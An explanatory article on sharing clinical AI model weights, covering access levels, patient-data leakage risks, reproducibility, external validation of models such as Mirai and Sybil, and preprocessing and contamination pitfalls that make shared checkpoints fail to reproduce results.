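# Sharing the weights of clinical AI models on public hubs: reproducibility and patient-data risks

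## What is released when a clinical model is shared?

Clinical AI models are programs that learn from patient data to do medical tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray or picking out the diagnoses in a doctor's notes. Researchers and companies often put the trained model on a model hub, a website that stores model files for others to download. Hugging Face is a general-purpose hub, and PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, also hosts models. Others can then test the model, compare it with their own and adapt it to new work. But the training data often comes from patient records that only a small approved group may see, and a trained model can retain details of those records.

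Bio_ClinicalBERT and the Clinical-T5 models were trained on intensive-care notes from the same Boston hospital but released on very different terms. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) introduced Bio_ClinicalBERT, which was trained on about 2 million notes and released to everyone. Its Hugging Face page (*Bio_ClinicalBERT*, emilyalsentzer) lists an MIT licence, which allows copying, modification and resale with almost no conditions. *Clinical-T5* (Lehman and Johnson, 2023) introduced four models trained on the same collection of notes plus a newer one from the hospital. Access to these models is restricted to approved PhysioNet users who sign an agreement. When a Hugging Face employee, nbroad, asked *When will the model be released?*, the Clinical-T5 team answered that a public release was unlikely any time soon. They had not tested for leakage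 and worried that the model might generate text directly from a clinical note.

The difference is partly due to the models themselves. Bio_ClinicalBERT fills in missing words, while Clinical-T5 has a decoder, which generates text. Lehman and Johnson considered leakage more likely in models with a decoder. This is a reason to worry about Clinical-T5, but it doesn't show that Bio_ClinicalBERT is safe. Alsentzer and colleagues don't mention leakage among the three limitations they list for their work, which are a simple architecture, notes from a single hospital, and poor results on de-identification tasks. They were also writing a year before the 2020 study of training-data extraction that Lehman and Johnson cite as grounds for caution.

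### Weights, checkpoints and classifiers

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for any input. Bio_ClinicalBERT's main weights file is 436 megabytes, which is about 109 million weights at four bytes each. Training starts from an initial set of weights and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the model's error on a task. For a model like Bio_ClinicalBERT, the task is to guess words hidden in clinical notes. Given "the patient has a [blank] of ankle sprains", it should guess "history". No one copies the notes into the weights file, but every adjustment to the weights depends on them.

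A checkpoint is a file of the weights saved at one point in training. The emilyalsentzer page includes one from step 150,000 that is 1.31 gigabytes, three times the size of the main weights file. It is probably larger because it also holds two running averages per weight, which the training software needs to resume training where it stopped. People who upload a checkpoint may therefore be publishing somewhat more than the finished model.

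Both models are pretrained, meaning their makers trained them on a large body of data for others to adapt. Bio_ClinicalBERT was itself adapted in two steps from Google's BERT, which learned from general text. Another group trained BERT further on biomedical papers to make BioBERT, and Alsentzer and colleagues then trained BioBERT on hospital notes. They estimated that their whole procedure took 17 to 18 days on a single graphics processor, and said they released the result because some laboratories lacked the resources to repeat it.

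A classifier is a model that assigns labels or probabilities, and the usual way to build one is to add a small output layer to a pretrained model. Alsentzer and colleagues did this for a test called MedNLI, in which the model reads two clinical sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pretrained model turns the pair of sentences into a list of 768 numbers, $h$. The output layer computes one score per label,

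$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of 3 × 768 weights and $b$ holds three more. A standard formula, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and −1, for example, become 84%, 11% and 4%. The new layer has only 2,307 weights, and they start out random, which is why the usual software warns anyone who loads Bio_ClinicalBERT as a classifier to train it before using its predictions. With that training the model reached 82.7% accuracy on MedNLI, against 77.6% for general BERT and 80.8% for BioBERT. An X-ray classifier works the same way, with an image in place of the sentences.

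In these experiments, the adaptation changed the pretrained weights as well as the new layer. Someone who adapts Bio_ClinicalBERT to their own hospital's records in this way and publishes the result is releasing weights trained on the records of both the Boston patients and their hospital's patients.

### What is in the download

The weights are useless without some smaller files. The table sets out what a full release may contain, with examples from the two models.

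| Part | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Bio_ClinicalBERT: a 436 MB file, plus versions for other software |
| Configuration | The model's shape, such as the number and width of its layers | Bio_ClinicalBERT: a text file of 385 bytes |
| Tokenizer, or image preprocessing | Cutting text into pieces and numbering them; resizing and rescaling images | Bio_ClinicalBERT: a 213 kB vocabulary |
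| Label list | Matching each output to a finding, such as "pneumonia" | Neither model needs one until someone makes it a classifier |
| Code | Preparing data, training, testing | Clinical-T5: a script for preparing notes |
| Model card | A description of training data, intended uses and limits | Bio_ClinicalBERT: a short README file |
| Licence | What users may legally do | MIT for Bio_ClinicalBERT; PhysioNet's credentialed licence for Clinical-T5 |

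Many releases include less than this. The file list for *MedVAE*, a medical-image model that Stanford MIMI Group released under an MIT licence, showed a folder of weights, a README and one housekeeping file.

The small files released with the weights can matter a good deal. The Boston notes have bracketed placeholders in place of names and dates. Before training, Lehman and Johnson replaced each kind of placeholder with a single special symbol and added those symbols to the model's vocabulary. The script lets users convert new notes in the same way. Without this step, the model receives strings of characters that it was not trained on.

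### The patient data behind the weights

The notes come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), the main example of a restricted dataset, meaning patient data available only to approved users who accept conditions. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than forty thousand patients who stayed in critical care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. The records include vital signs taken roughly every hour, laboratory results, medications, notes, imaging reports and deaths. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), is larger, covering 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022.

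MIMIC is de-identified, meaning that its makers removed or replaced certain identifiers. For MIMIC-III they followed HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which lists eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, addresses and dates. They shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, keeping the intervals between them the same. Patients over 89 appear in the data as more than 300 years old.

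Free text is harder to de-identify than a table because a name can appear anywhere in a note. Johnson and colleagues used software that looks words up in dictionaries and searches for patterns, such as the layout of a telephone number. This software can miss identifying details, and the illness, treatment and order of events that it correctly leaves in place may also be distinctive. The hospital's and MIT's ethics boards waived individual consent because the project did not affect care and the data was de-identified. The patients' protection therefore rests on the de-identification and the conditions of access.

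Those conditions are in a data use agreement, the contract that sets out what an approved user may do. PhysioNet's current version has ten clauses. Users promise not to try to identify anyone, not to share access to the data, to keep it secure and to use it only for lawful scientific research. They also promise to report anything they find that might identify a person, which suggests that the data custodian (the body that holds the data and decides who may use it) expects some identifying information to remain after cleaning. None of the ten clauses mentions models. The MIMIC team addressed them in a separate guideline in April 2024, after both Bio_ClinicalBERT and Clinical-T5 had appeared. Under that guideline, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, users should treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information and share it only on PhysioNet, under the agreement that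 covers the source data. Other custodians have their own rules.

### Four levels of access

Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model such as Bio_ClinicalBERT. Its makers cannot know everyone who has a copy and have no practical way to recall those copies.

In a gated release, users must identify themselves or accept terms before downloading, but these requirements can be minimal. Google's *MedGemma model card* covers a family of medical models that read text and images. To get access through its page, a visitor logs in to Hugging Face and agrees to Google's terms, and the site processes the request immediately. Google then has an account name and an agreement to rely on if something goes wrong, but nobody has checked who the visitor is or what they will use the model for. Companies commonly describe models released on these terms as "open", so readers cannot tell from that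 word alone which level of release applies.

A credentialed release is open only to users approved for the underlying restricted data. To download Clinical-T5, a researcher must hold PhysioNet credentials, complete a course on research with human data and sign the data use agreement. Approval for MIMIC-III itself takes at least a week. The rationale is that a model does little harm if it leaks some of its training data to people already entitled to read all of it. This holds only if those people keep the files to themselves, so Lehman and Johnson tell users not to share the models.

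With hosted access, users send a question or an image to the operator's server and get an answer back, but never receive the model's weights. The operator can log queries, limit their number and switch the model off, none of which is possible once the weights are on someone else's machine. However, the operator can also change the model without notice, which can make research results harder to reproduce. Google Research's *MedGemma* cites this as a reason to prefer downloads, since downloaded weights stay frozen while a hosted model may change. The right level of access for a model depends on what it might leak and what others would gain from having it.

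### Leakage, and a way to score it

The privacy risks are membership inference, extraction and re-identification. Membership inference is working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data, which is damaging when membership is revealing, as with a model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic. Extraction is getting a model to reproduce content from its training data, such as a sentence from a discharge summary. Re-identification is linking an unnamed record or output to a particular person, perhaps by matching a rare injury and its circumstances to a newspaper story. One can happen without the others. A note extracted from a model trained on MIMIC would normally have placeholders where the names were, so whoever extracted it would still have to work out whose it was.

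Researchers often score both medical classifiers and membership inference attacks with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a classifier gives three patients with pneumonia the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four patients without it 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. The patient at 0.9 outranks all four patients without pneumonia, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.4 outrank three each, so the classifier ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83, and it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means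 a 90% chance of pneumonia. The calculation is the same for a membership inference attack, where the positive cases are records that were in the training data and the negative cases are records that were not.

### The scale of current releases

Bio_ClinicalBERT is small by present standards. On 3 December 2026 Google released MedGemma 2, which Mohta and Golden (2026) call the company's most advanced open model for health AI in *Introducing MedGemma 2*. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, the larger of its two versions has 25.2 billion weights, about 230 times as many as Bio_ClinicalBERT. The smaller version can run offline on a phone. MedGemma 2 is a gated release by the definitions above, because users on Hugging Face must first accept Google's terms, which include a policy on prohibited uses.

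The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026) that the MedGemma family has passed 10 million downloads and 60,000 users since 2025, and that developers have built more than 1,000 derivative models from it. Any of those derivatives may have been trained on further patient data.

自由時報 describes MedGemma 2's training data as medical data that is de-identified or used with authorisation, covering electronic health records, medical literature, chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, pathology slides, retinal images, electrocardiograms and surgical video. Patients and hospitals cannot tell from this list whether their own records are likely to be included. Google was more specific about the first MedGemma. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists the training data by dataset, including 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, the chest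 X-ray collection that goes with MIMIC. Those images come from the same Boston hospital as the notes used to train Clinical-T5, and anyone with a Hugging Face account who accepts the terms can access the model trained on them.

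## What can others check once they have the weights?

Outside researchers may want to rerun a clinical model on the same data to see whether they get the reported figures, retrain it from the published description to see whether the method works for others, test the finished model on new patients, or adapt it to another hospital. The weights are essential for some of these tasks but almost useless for retraining the model from its description.

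| Aim | What an outsider needs | If the training data is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model on the same data | Weights, code for making predictions, the original test data | Possible if the test data is open, or if its custodian approves the outsider |
| Retrain it from the description | Training data, training code, all settings | Not possible exactly; an outsider can only try the method on other data |
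| Test it on new patients | Weights, code for making predictions, records of patients whose outcomes are known | Possible with the weights, or with a copy the developer supplies on its own terms |
| Adapt it to a new hospital | Weights and that hospital's records | Possible with the weights |

*Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* used nine openly available image collections and one hospital cohort whose ethics approval forbids sharing its images. The researchers released the weights and all the code, so anyone can rerun the model on the open collections, but not on the hospital's images.

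Weights are little help to anyone trying to repeat a model's training, because they record only the end result. Repeating it is especially hard for medical language models, which usually start from a general model built by a technology company. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares the openness of many medical models and points out that the makers of the usual starting models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, have not disclosed their training data. Even if a team published every medical record it used, outsiders still could not repeat the whole training. The only models in the comparison that are open at every stage are the paper's own, which start from three fully documented general models.

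McDermott and colleagues (2021) divided reproducibility in health AI in a similar way, and *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) restates their scheme. Technical reproducibility means getting the exact reported results from the same code and dataset. Statistical reproducibility means getting equivalent results from resampled data or different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Conceptual reproducibility means that the claim holds in a new but similar setting, such as another hospital. Wu and colleagues treat technical reproducibility as the foundation for the other two. But when the weights are public, others can test a model in a new setting without the original data. A team in Mexico tested a breast cancer model from Boston on its own patients without the Boston mammograms. Wu and colleagues' claim that it is virtually impossible to investigate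 how new models perform in different clinical settings without the code and data is therefore too strong for models with public weights.

### How often researchers share data, code and weights

A minority of medical AI papers share their code, and far fewer share their weights. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a May 2026 review, found that 65 of 371 studies (17.5%) shared at least part of their code, publicly or on request. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cervical cancer models, found that 6 of 153 studies shared code and 20 described their data as freely available.

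*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count of code sharing. It covers 3,967 papers on models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, all of which cited TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting such models. The team used a language model to read the papers, and two people checked its work on 500 of them. Overall, 12.2% of the papers shared code, and the rate rose from 4.5% in 2016 to 15.8% in 2025. The rate is probably lower in the wider literature, since these papers were written with a reporting guideline in mind.

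In 2025, 29.7% of papers citing TRIPOD+AI shared their code, compared with 11.8% of papers citing the original TRIPOD guideline. The newer version explicitly encourages authors to make code available, which may have helped, but authors who cite it may also be more used to sharing code.

Shared code is often hard to run. Sounack and colleagues examined the 380 code repositories they could download. Only 37.6% listed the software their code depends on, and 21.6% gave version numbers. The review excluded model checkpoints, so its figures don't show how many teams released weights.

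Wu and colleagues searched 2,610 health AI papers from 2018 to 2024 for the names of well-known public datasets and code-hosting sites. They report that 74% of the papers used private data or shared no code. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because when they read 30 of the papers, they found that half used public data, while the automatic search had found it in only a third. However, they also counted MIMIC as public, although it is open only to approved users.

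The best figures on the availability of weights cover papers from 2022. In *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked whether a reader could run the models from 268 studies in five leading radiology journals on new patients. For deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, this normally required access to both the weights and the code for making predictions. Only 13 of the 113 deep learning studies (11.5%) met this standard, and none of the 17 that dealt with X-rays or mammograms did.

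Almost twice as many of the deep learning studies, 25, had published their training code. Lee and colleagues argue that this is not enough for outside testing, because nobody can recreate the model from training code without the original data and settings, and a model retrained on similar data may perform differently. Traditional regression models were available much more often, in 88 of 120 cases, partly because their weights are a few coefficients that fit in a table in the paper, where authors often include them by default.

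### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

The best-known argument over withheld weights began in 2020, when McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI system could outperform radiologists at reading mammograms in some settings. They released neither the code nor the weights. *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) replied that withholding them undermined the scientific value of the work.

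Haibe-Kains and colleagues complained partly that the paper left out details needed to retrain the system. For two of the system's three neural networks, it did not give the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It also omitted the settings for the random changes made to images during training. Google had said it could not release the training code because the code depended on internal tools and hardware. Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied that Google could have published the code anyway, with documentation and a few artificial examples.

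They thought sharing the weights should be simple, except that a model might reveal something about the patients it was trained on. To address that risk, they suggested training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. If the images had to stay private, Google could still publish the model's prediction and the true label for each case so that others could redo the statistics. It could also give a few independent investigators access to check the analysis.

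McKinney and colleagues defended each decision in a reply published alongside Haibe-Kains and colleagues' critique. They said that any researcher could apply for their largest dataset, a British collection called OPTIMAM, but that the American data belonged to a hospital system that had shared it with Google as a trusted party, so Google could not pass it on. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They wrote that most of the code was built on software Google had already released, and that much of the rest moved data around Google's own computers and would be of little use to anyone else.

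They gave several reasons for withholding the weights. Regulators commonly treat this kind of software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. It was also unsettled who would be liable for harm, and development had to remain commercially sustainable. Finally, they thought open release was premature because the training data was private or restricted, and there was growing evidence that weights can expose training data.

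The addendum and OPTIMAM gave outsiders a reasonable start on retraining the model, at least on data from British patients. But the reply did not let anyone test the finished system on new patients, which is the check that matters most to a hospital considering it. To support their privacy argument, McKinney and colleagues cited research on other models but reported no leakage test on their own model. Differential privacy, which their critics proposed, would not have addressed the device and liability arguments, because those would apply even to a model that leaked nothing.

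Google has since tested its technology with chosen partners. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports studies by Google researchers with several British hospitals and universities. Other developers still give similar reasons for withholding. The code for the model in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) is proprietary. Academics can ask for the model and parts of the code, and the developers weigh each request against privacy, intellectual property and commercial considerations.

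### Testing released models on new patients

Mirai shows what outsiders can do when developers release the weights. It estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from the four standard mammogram views. Its developers trained it on about 210,000 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, all taken on Hologic machines, and released it under the MIT licence.

Researchers often score such models with the concordance index, the probability that, of two women, the one who develops cancer sooner had the higher risk score. It uses the same scale as the AUROC. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, Mirai scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on its original test sets from the US, Sweden and Taiwan.

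Later results have mostly been lower. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, Avendano, Marino and colleagues (2024) ran Mirai on mammograms from 3,110 women at a private hospital in Mexico, 76 of whom developed cancer during follow-up. The concordance index was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). They also cite a validation by Omoleye and colleagues in a racially diverse group with many high-risk women, where the AUROC was 0.71 for cancer within one year and 0.65 within five.

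Mirai was still of some use in Mexico. It predicted almost exactly the number of cancers that occurred, and women in its high-risk group, roughly the top tenth of scores, were 2.7 times as likely to develop cancer as the rest. However, it was only moderately good at telling which women were at risk. On mammograms from a second manufacturer, IMS, the concordance index fell to 0.55, but only 11 of those women developed cancer, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

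The largest of these tests, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026), compared Mirai with a model from Google and two from other companies. It used 112,621 mammograms from two British screening sites, all of which had been read as clear. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women developed cancer. The team ran all four models on its own computers, which the companies could not access. The AUROCs were 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65, but by agreement with the companies the paper labels the models only as DL-1 to DL-4, so readers can't tell which score is Mirai's.

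The Google model in this comparison is a descendant of the system in the disputed 2020 paper and came from the same dataset. Its weights are not public. Outsiders eventually tested it because Google supplied a copy, but they could not publish its score under its name. By contrast, researchers approved to use the British mammograms can download Mirai, run it and see which set of results it matches.

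The same study helps explain why results vary so much between validations. All four models were better at predicting cancers that appeared before the next screening appointment (AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77) than later ones (0.65 to 0.69). Rothwell and colleagues suggest that the models partly pick up faint signs of cancers that are already there. A validation that includes more of these early cancers will therefore tend to produce a better score, which is one reason the gap between 0.81 and 0.63 may not be due only to the change of patients. Equipment also affected one model, which scored 0.62 on Philips machines and 0.68 on GE machines.

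To check a model for bias, an outside auditor needs the weights and a large set of patients with known outcomes and good demographic records. Few hospitals have such a dataset. Rothwell and colleagues could not compare ethnic groups because ethnicity was recorded for fewer than 30% of the women.

Sybil predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. According to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, its developers trained it on about 15,000 low-dose scans from a large US screening trial, and it performed well on screening scans from two other sites. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* describes a harder test on hospital patients with lung nodules that had not gone away, in which Sybil's AUROC for cancer within a year was 0.666.

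Many of these patients had scans unlike the ones Sybil was built for, including 167 with contrast dye. But the AUROC was still only 0.678 among the 121 patients with plain CT scans, so the type of scan explains little of the result. A likelier explanation is that everyone in the study had a nodule, so distinguishing people with nodules from people without them couldn't raise Sybil's AUROC. The result gives a hospital good reason not to use Sybil in a nodule clinic on the strength of its screening results, though it doesn't show that Sybil fails in screening.

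Comparing several models is more informative when one team runs them all on the same images. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) introduced software that sets up each public model, runs it on a dataset the user chooses and calculates the same measures for all of them. The most popular public mammogram collections were old and small, so a tool like this is most useful to a hospital with its own images.

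### Adapting a model to another hospital

In the simplest adaptation, a hospital keeps the weights unchanged and adjusts only the score at which it acts. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes how a US team did this with Mirai. Before using the model on new patients, the team ran it on 114,229 of its own past mammograms to find the score that marked off the top tenth. A cutoff from elsewhere could have been badly wrong. In Avendano and colleagues' study, the equivalent cutoff was 0.033 on Hologic machines and 0.017 on IMS machines, so applying the Hologic figure to everyone would have missed many of the highest-scoring women scanned on IMS machines.

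A hospital can also train the model further. The most detailed evidence on this concerns models of structured health records, which work on coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results instead of free text. Wornow, Xu and colleagues surveyed the field in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (2023), when developers rarely released such models. Guo, Fries and colleagues write in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) that the lack of public models had held back research on how to improve such models.

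Guo and colleagues studied CLMBR-T-base, a model that had recently become available. It has 141 million weights and was trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. Several of the researchers were from Stanford, so the test was not fully independent. They tested the model on patient records from a children's hospital in Toronto, where the median age was 7, and from MIMIC, where it was 56. The model turned each patient's history into a list of numbers, and a simple regression used those numbers to predict eight outcomes, such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or low blood sugar.

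They compared this with gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, trained from scratch on each hospital's own data. They also tried continuing the Stanford model's training on local records before making predictions. The average AUROCs over the eight tasks were:

| Model | Toronto | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model as downloaded | 0.880 | 0.828 |
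| Stanford model with further local training | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The gains from the model as downloaded were small enough to be due to chance, but they became statistically significant after further local training. Gradient boosting still predicted long stays better at both hospitals.

The larger benefit was that the hospitals needed less local data. With further training, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled examples per task, fewer than 1% of those available, to match gradient boosting. Guo and colleagues also built a model of the same kind from scratch at each hospital, using all the local records. The Stanford model performed about as well as these after further training on 10% of the Toronto records or 40% of MIMIC. A small hospital may never have enough patients to train such a model alone, so downloading the weights could be its only way to get one.

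Results from Italy are less encouraging. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used the same Stanford model, without further training, to predict length of stay for 81,371 admissions to a hospital in Pavia. The best version using the Stanford model accounted for 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (R² = 0.705), against 68.5% for the best model based on counts of each patient's medical codes. The typical error was 3.0 days, compared with 3.1 or more for the count-based models. In rehabilitation and oncology, the count-based models did slightly better.

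Much of the overall score came from easily available facts. A model given only the patient's age, sex, department and recent admissions already reached 0.5. Nicora and colleagues consider the errors too large for clinical use.

The Stanford model recognises a fixed list of 26,249 medical codes. The Pavia team could translate 98% of its diagnosis codes into that list but only 36% of its drug codes, so most of what patients were prescribed was missing from the model's input. Length of stay was also the Stanford model's worst task relative to gradient boosting in North America. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that further training on Italian records might have helped, but Nicora and colleagues did not try it.

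### Fixed weights and changing services

All four aims depend on the model staying the same while people study it. Downloaded weights stay the same, but a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

For one of the surveys above, Sounack and colleagues screened papers with a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025, which runs on OpenAI's servers. They published their code, but anyone repeating the screening needs OpenAI to keep offering that version. For another, Wu and colleagues sorted papers by topic with OpenBioLLM-70b, which has public weights, so others can repeat that step without relying on its developer.

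*Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* argues for published weights in general but does not recommend them for every study. Closed models often perform better or have features that open ones lack. Even with the weights and the small files that go with them, an exact rerun can depend on the software, the hardware and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

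Fixed weights may matter more as regulation develops. Guo and colleagues expect that hospitals may one day have to use weights that have passed some form of certification, which would mean little if the model could change afterwards. Privacy researchers can also test a downloaded model for leaked patient data as thoroughly as they like, without asking its developer, but anyone who wants to extract that data can do the same.

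## When does a shared checkpoint fail to reproduce a result?

Running downloaded weights on the original test data may give a different score from the published one, usually because something other than the weights has changed. The score may also match the published one but be misleading because the model was trained on data from the test patients.

### One X-ray, several answers

TorchXRayVision is a free library of chest X-ray models and datasets. Its classifiers expect pixel values between −1024 and 1024, a range whose origin *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes as arbitrary. An ordinary 8-bit image has values $v$ from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the conversion is

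$$x = 1024\left(\frac{2v}{255} - 1\right).$$

The scaling used in training converts a pixel value of 200 to 582. Much image software divides by 255 instead, which converts the same pixel to 0.78. The whole X-ray then lies between 0 and 1, a tiny part of the range the model was trained on, so the model receives a nearly uniform grey square but still returns a probability for every finding.

Smaller differences are harder to spot. The library scales pixels using the range of values a file could contain, because scaling by each image's own darkest and brightest pixels would change its contrast. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), an early study that used the library, also cropped images that weren't square before shrinking them to 224 × 224 pixels. A user who squashes them into a square instead changes the shape of the lungs in the model's input.

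Suppose the scaling is right. The library's documentation prints a sample prediction that begins 0.36, 0.72, 0.90. It also prints the labels of CheXpert, a Stanford X-ray dataset, which come in a different order. Someone who matches the model's outputs to the dataset's list gets a different patient:

| Output | Finding on the model's list | Finding on the CheXpert list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Atelectasis |
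| 0.72 | Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) |
| 0.90 | Infiltration (hazy patches) | Consolidation |

The first label matches, so checking only that finding would miss the mistake. The list of labels depends on the weights. The library attaches the right list to each model, but a weights file shared on its own may come without one. Some of the library's models also return a blank for findings that were missing from their training data. A script that turns blanks into zeros would report those findings as absent.

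The last step is the threshold. For each finding, the library's makers found the raw score $t$ that best separated sick from healthy patients on held-out data. They then rescaled the outputs so that $t$ lands on 0.5:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x}{2t} & x \le t \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1-x}{2(1-t)} & x > t \end{cases}$$

If $t$ is 0.1, the rescaling turns a raw score of 0.2 into 0.56, which counts as positive. Without the rescaling, a user who applies the usual cutoff of 0.5 would call the same patient negative. The AUROC is the same either way, so a user who checks only the AUROC won't notice the problem.

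### Prompts and scoring code

With language models, the wording of the instruction is part of the preprocessing. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), the paper behind Clinical-T5, also tested Flan-T5-XXL, a general model from Google, on MedNLI. Accuracy on the validation data fell from 83.5% to 62% when the prompt listed the three possible answers in a different order and ended with "Answer:". The team also counted any reply that contained none of the three answers as "neutral". Counting those replies as errors would change the score.

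Because of a coding error, the smallest Clinical-T5 model trained from scratch has a lowercase vocabulary, while the others distinguish capitals. A user who pairs its weights with another model's tokenizer will feed it the wrong token IDs.

Even identical predictions can produce different scores if the metric is calculated differently. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) reran models that assign billing and diagnosis codes to notes. Earlier papers had miscalculated the models' macro F1, and correcting the calculation doubled the score. Macro F1 balances missed codes against false ones and weights rare and common codes equally.

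### When the weights and code still need the patients' notes

*What's in a Note?* (Naumann and Boag, 2018), a release on PhysioNet, looks complete. It includes word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that stand for the words in MIMIC-III notes, along with the script that prepared the notes, a snapshot of the study's code and a list of the software packages. The study compared ways of turning a whole note into numbers for a prediction model.

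Rerunning it takes four commands, the first of which builds the collection of notes. The vectors contain no patients, notes or outcomes, so the user also needs MIMIC-III to have anything to predict, as Naumann and Boag explain in their instructions. The extra burden is small here because PhysioNet requires credentials and a signed agreement for the vectors too.

Another hospital can use the vectors only if it cleans its notes the same way Naumann and Boag did. They removed the de-identification tags, replaced each phrase in capitals with a single symbol, grouped ages by decade and replaced all other numbers with one symbol. If a hospital skips these steps, many of its words will have no vector, or the wrong one.

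The release's loading function is written for Python 2, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2020. Under Python 3, the function finishes without an error, but it stores an unexecuted instruction for each word instead of the 300 numbers.

### Test data that was also training data

Bio_ClinicalBERT's training text included every note in MIMIC-III. Suppose a researcher labels some of these notes, splits them into a training set and a test set, fine-tunes the model on the training set, and scores it on the test set. The split keeps the test labels out of fine-tuning, but the model had already been trained on the text of the test notes. If that earlier training helps, the score will be higher than it would be for new patients, and everyone who repeats the test will get the same inflated score.

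Alsentzer and colleagues knew that two of their five tests used MIMIC notes, but they left those notes in the training text. They expected the bias to be negligible because the tests drew on such a small part of the collection. That argument is weak because the bias depends on how much of the test the model has seen, and for MedNLI it had seen the source of essentially every first sentence.

The model hadn't seen the answers, which is a better reason not to worry. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) distinguishes contamination with the text of a test from contamination with its answers. In MedNLI, doctors wrote the second sentence of each pair specially for the test, so neither that sentence nor the label was in the notes. Other tests are less safe, such as predicting diagnoses from an admission note, because the discharge summary in the model's training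 text may list those diagnoses.

*Clinical Prompt Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2022) used Bio_ClinicalBERT on tasks built from MIMIC-III and acknowledged that the model might be "overly optimized" for that data. Contamination matters less here because the paper compared ways of adapting the same model, and it should help each method about equally.

### How much contamination raises a score

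The cleanest way to measure how test data in the training text affects scores is to add part of a test set to that text, keep the rest out, and compare the scores on the two parts. *Data Contamination* (2022) describes this design for tests whose labels are in the training text. Alsentzer and colleagues ran no similar experiment on Bio_ClinicalBERT.

The best evidence on training with unlabelled test text comes from outside medicine. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, trained two small language models on unlabelled text for 25 classification tasks, taken either from the test set or from separate examples. This extra training raised average accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, but using test-set text instead of separate examples changed the average by less than half a point in either direction. *EVA-02* (2023) reports a similarly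 small effect from training a model of general photographs on unlabelled test images.

Dubey's models were mostly trained on a single pass through the text. Bio_ClinicalBERT was trained similarly, since its 150,000 steps covered about 0.6 billion word pieces, or roughly one pass through MIMIC-III. The effect on its MedNLI score is therefore probably small, but this may not hold for a model trained on many passes through its notes.

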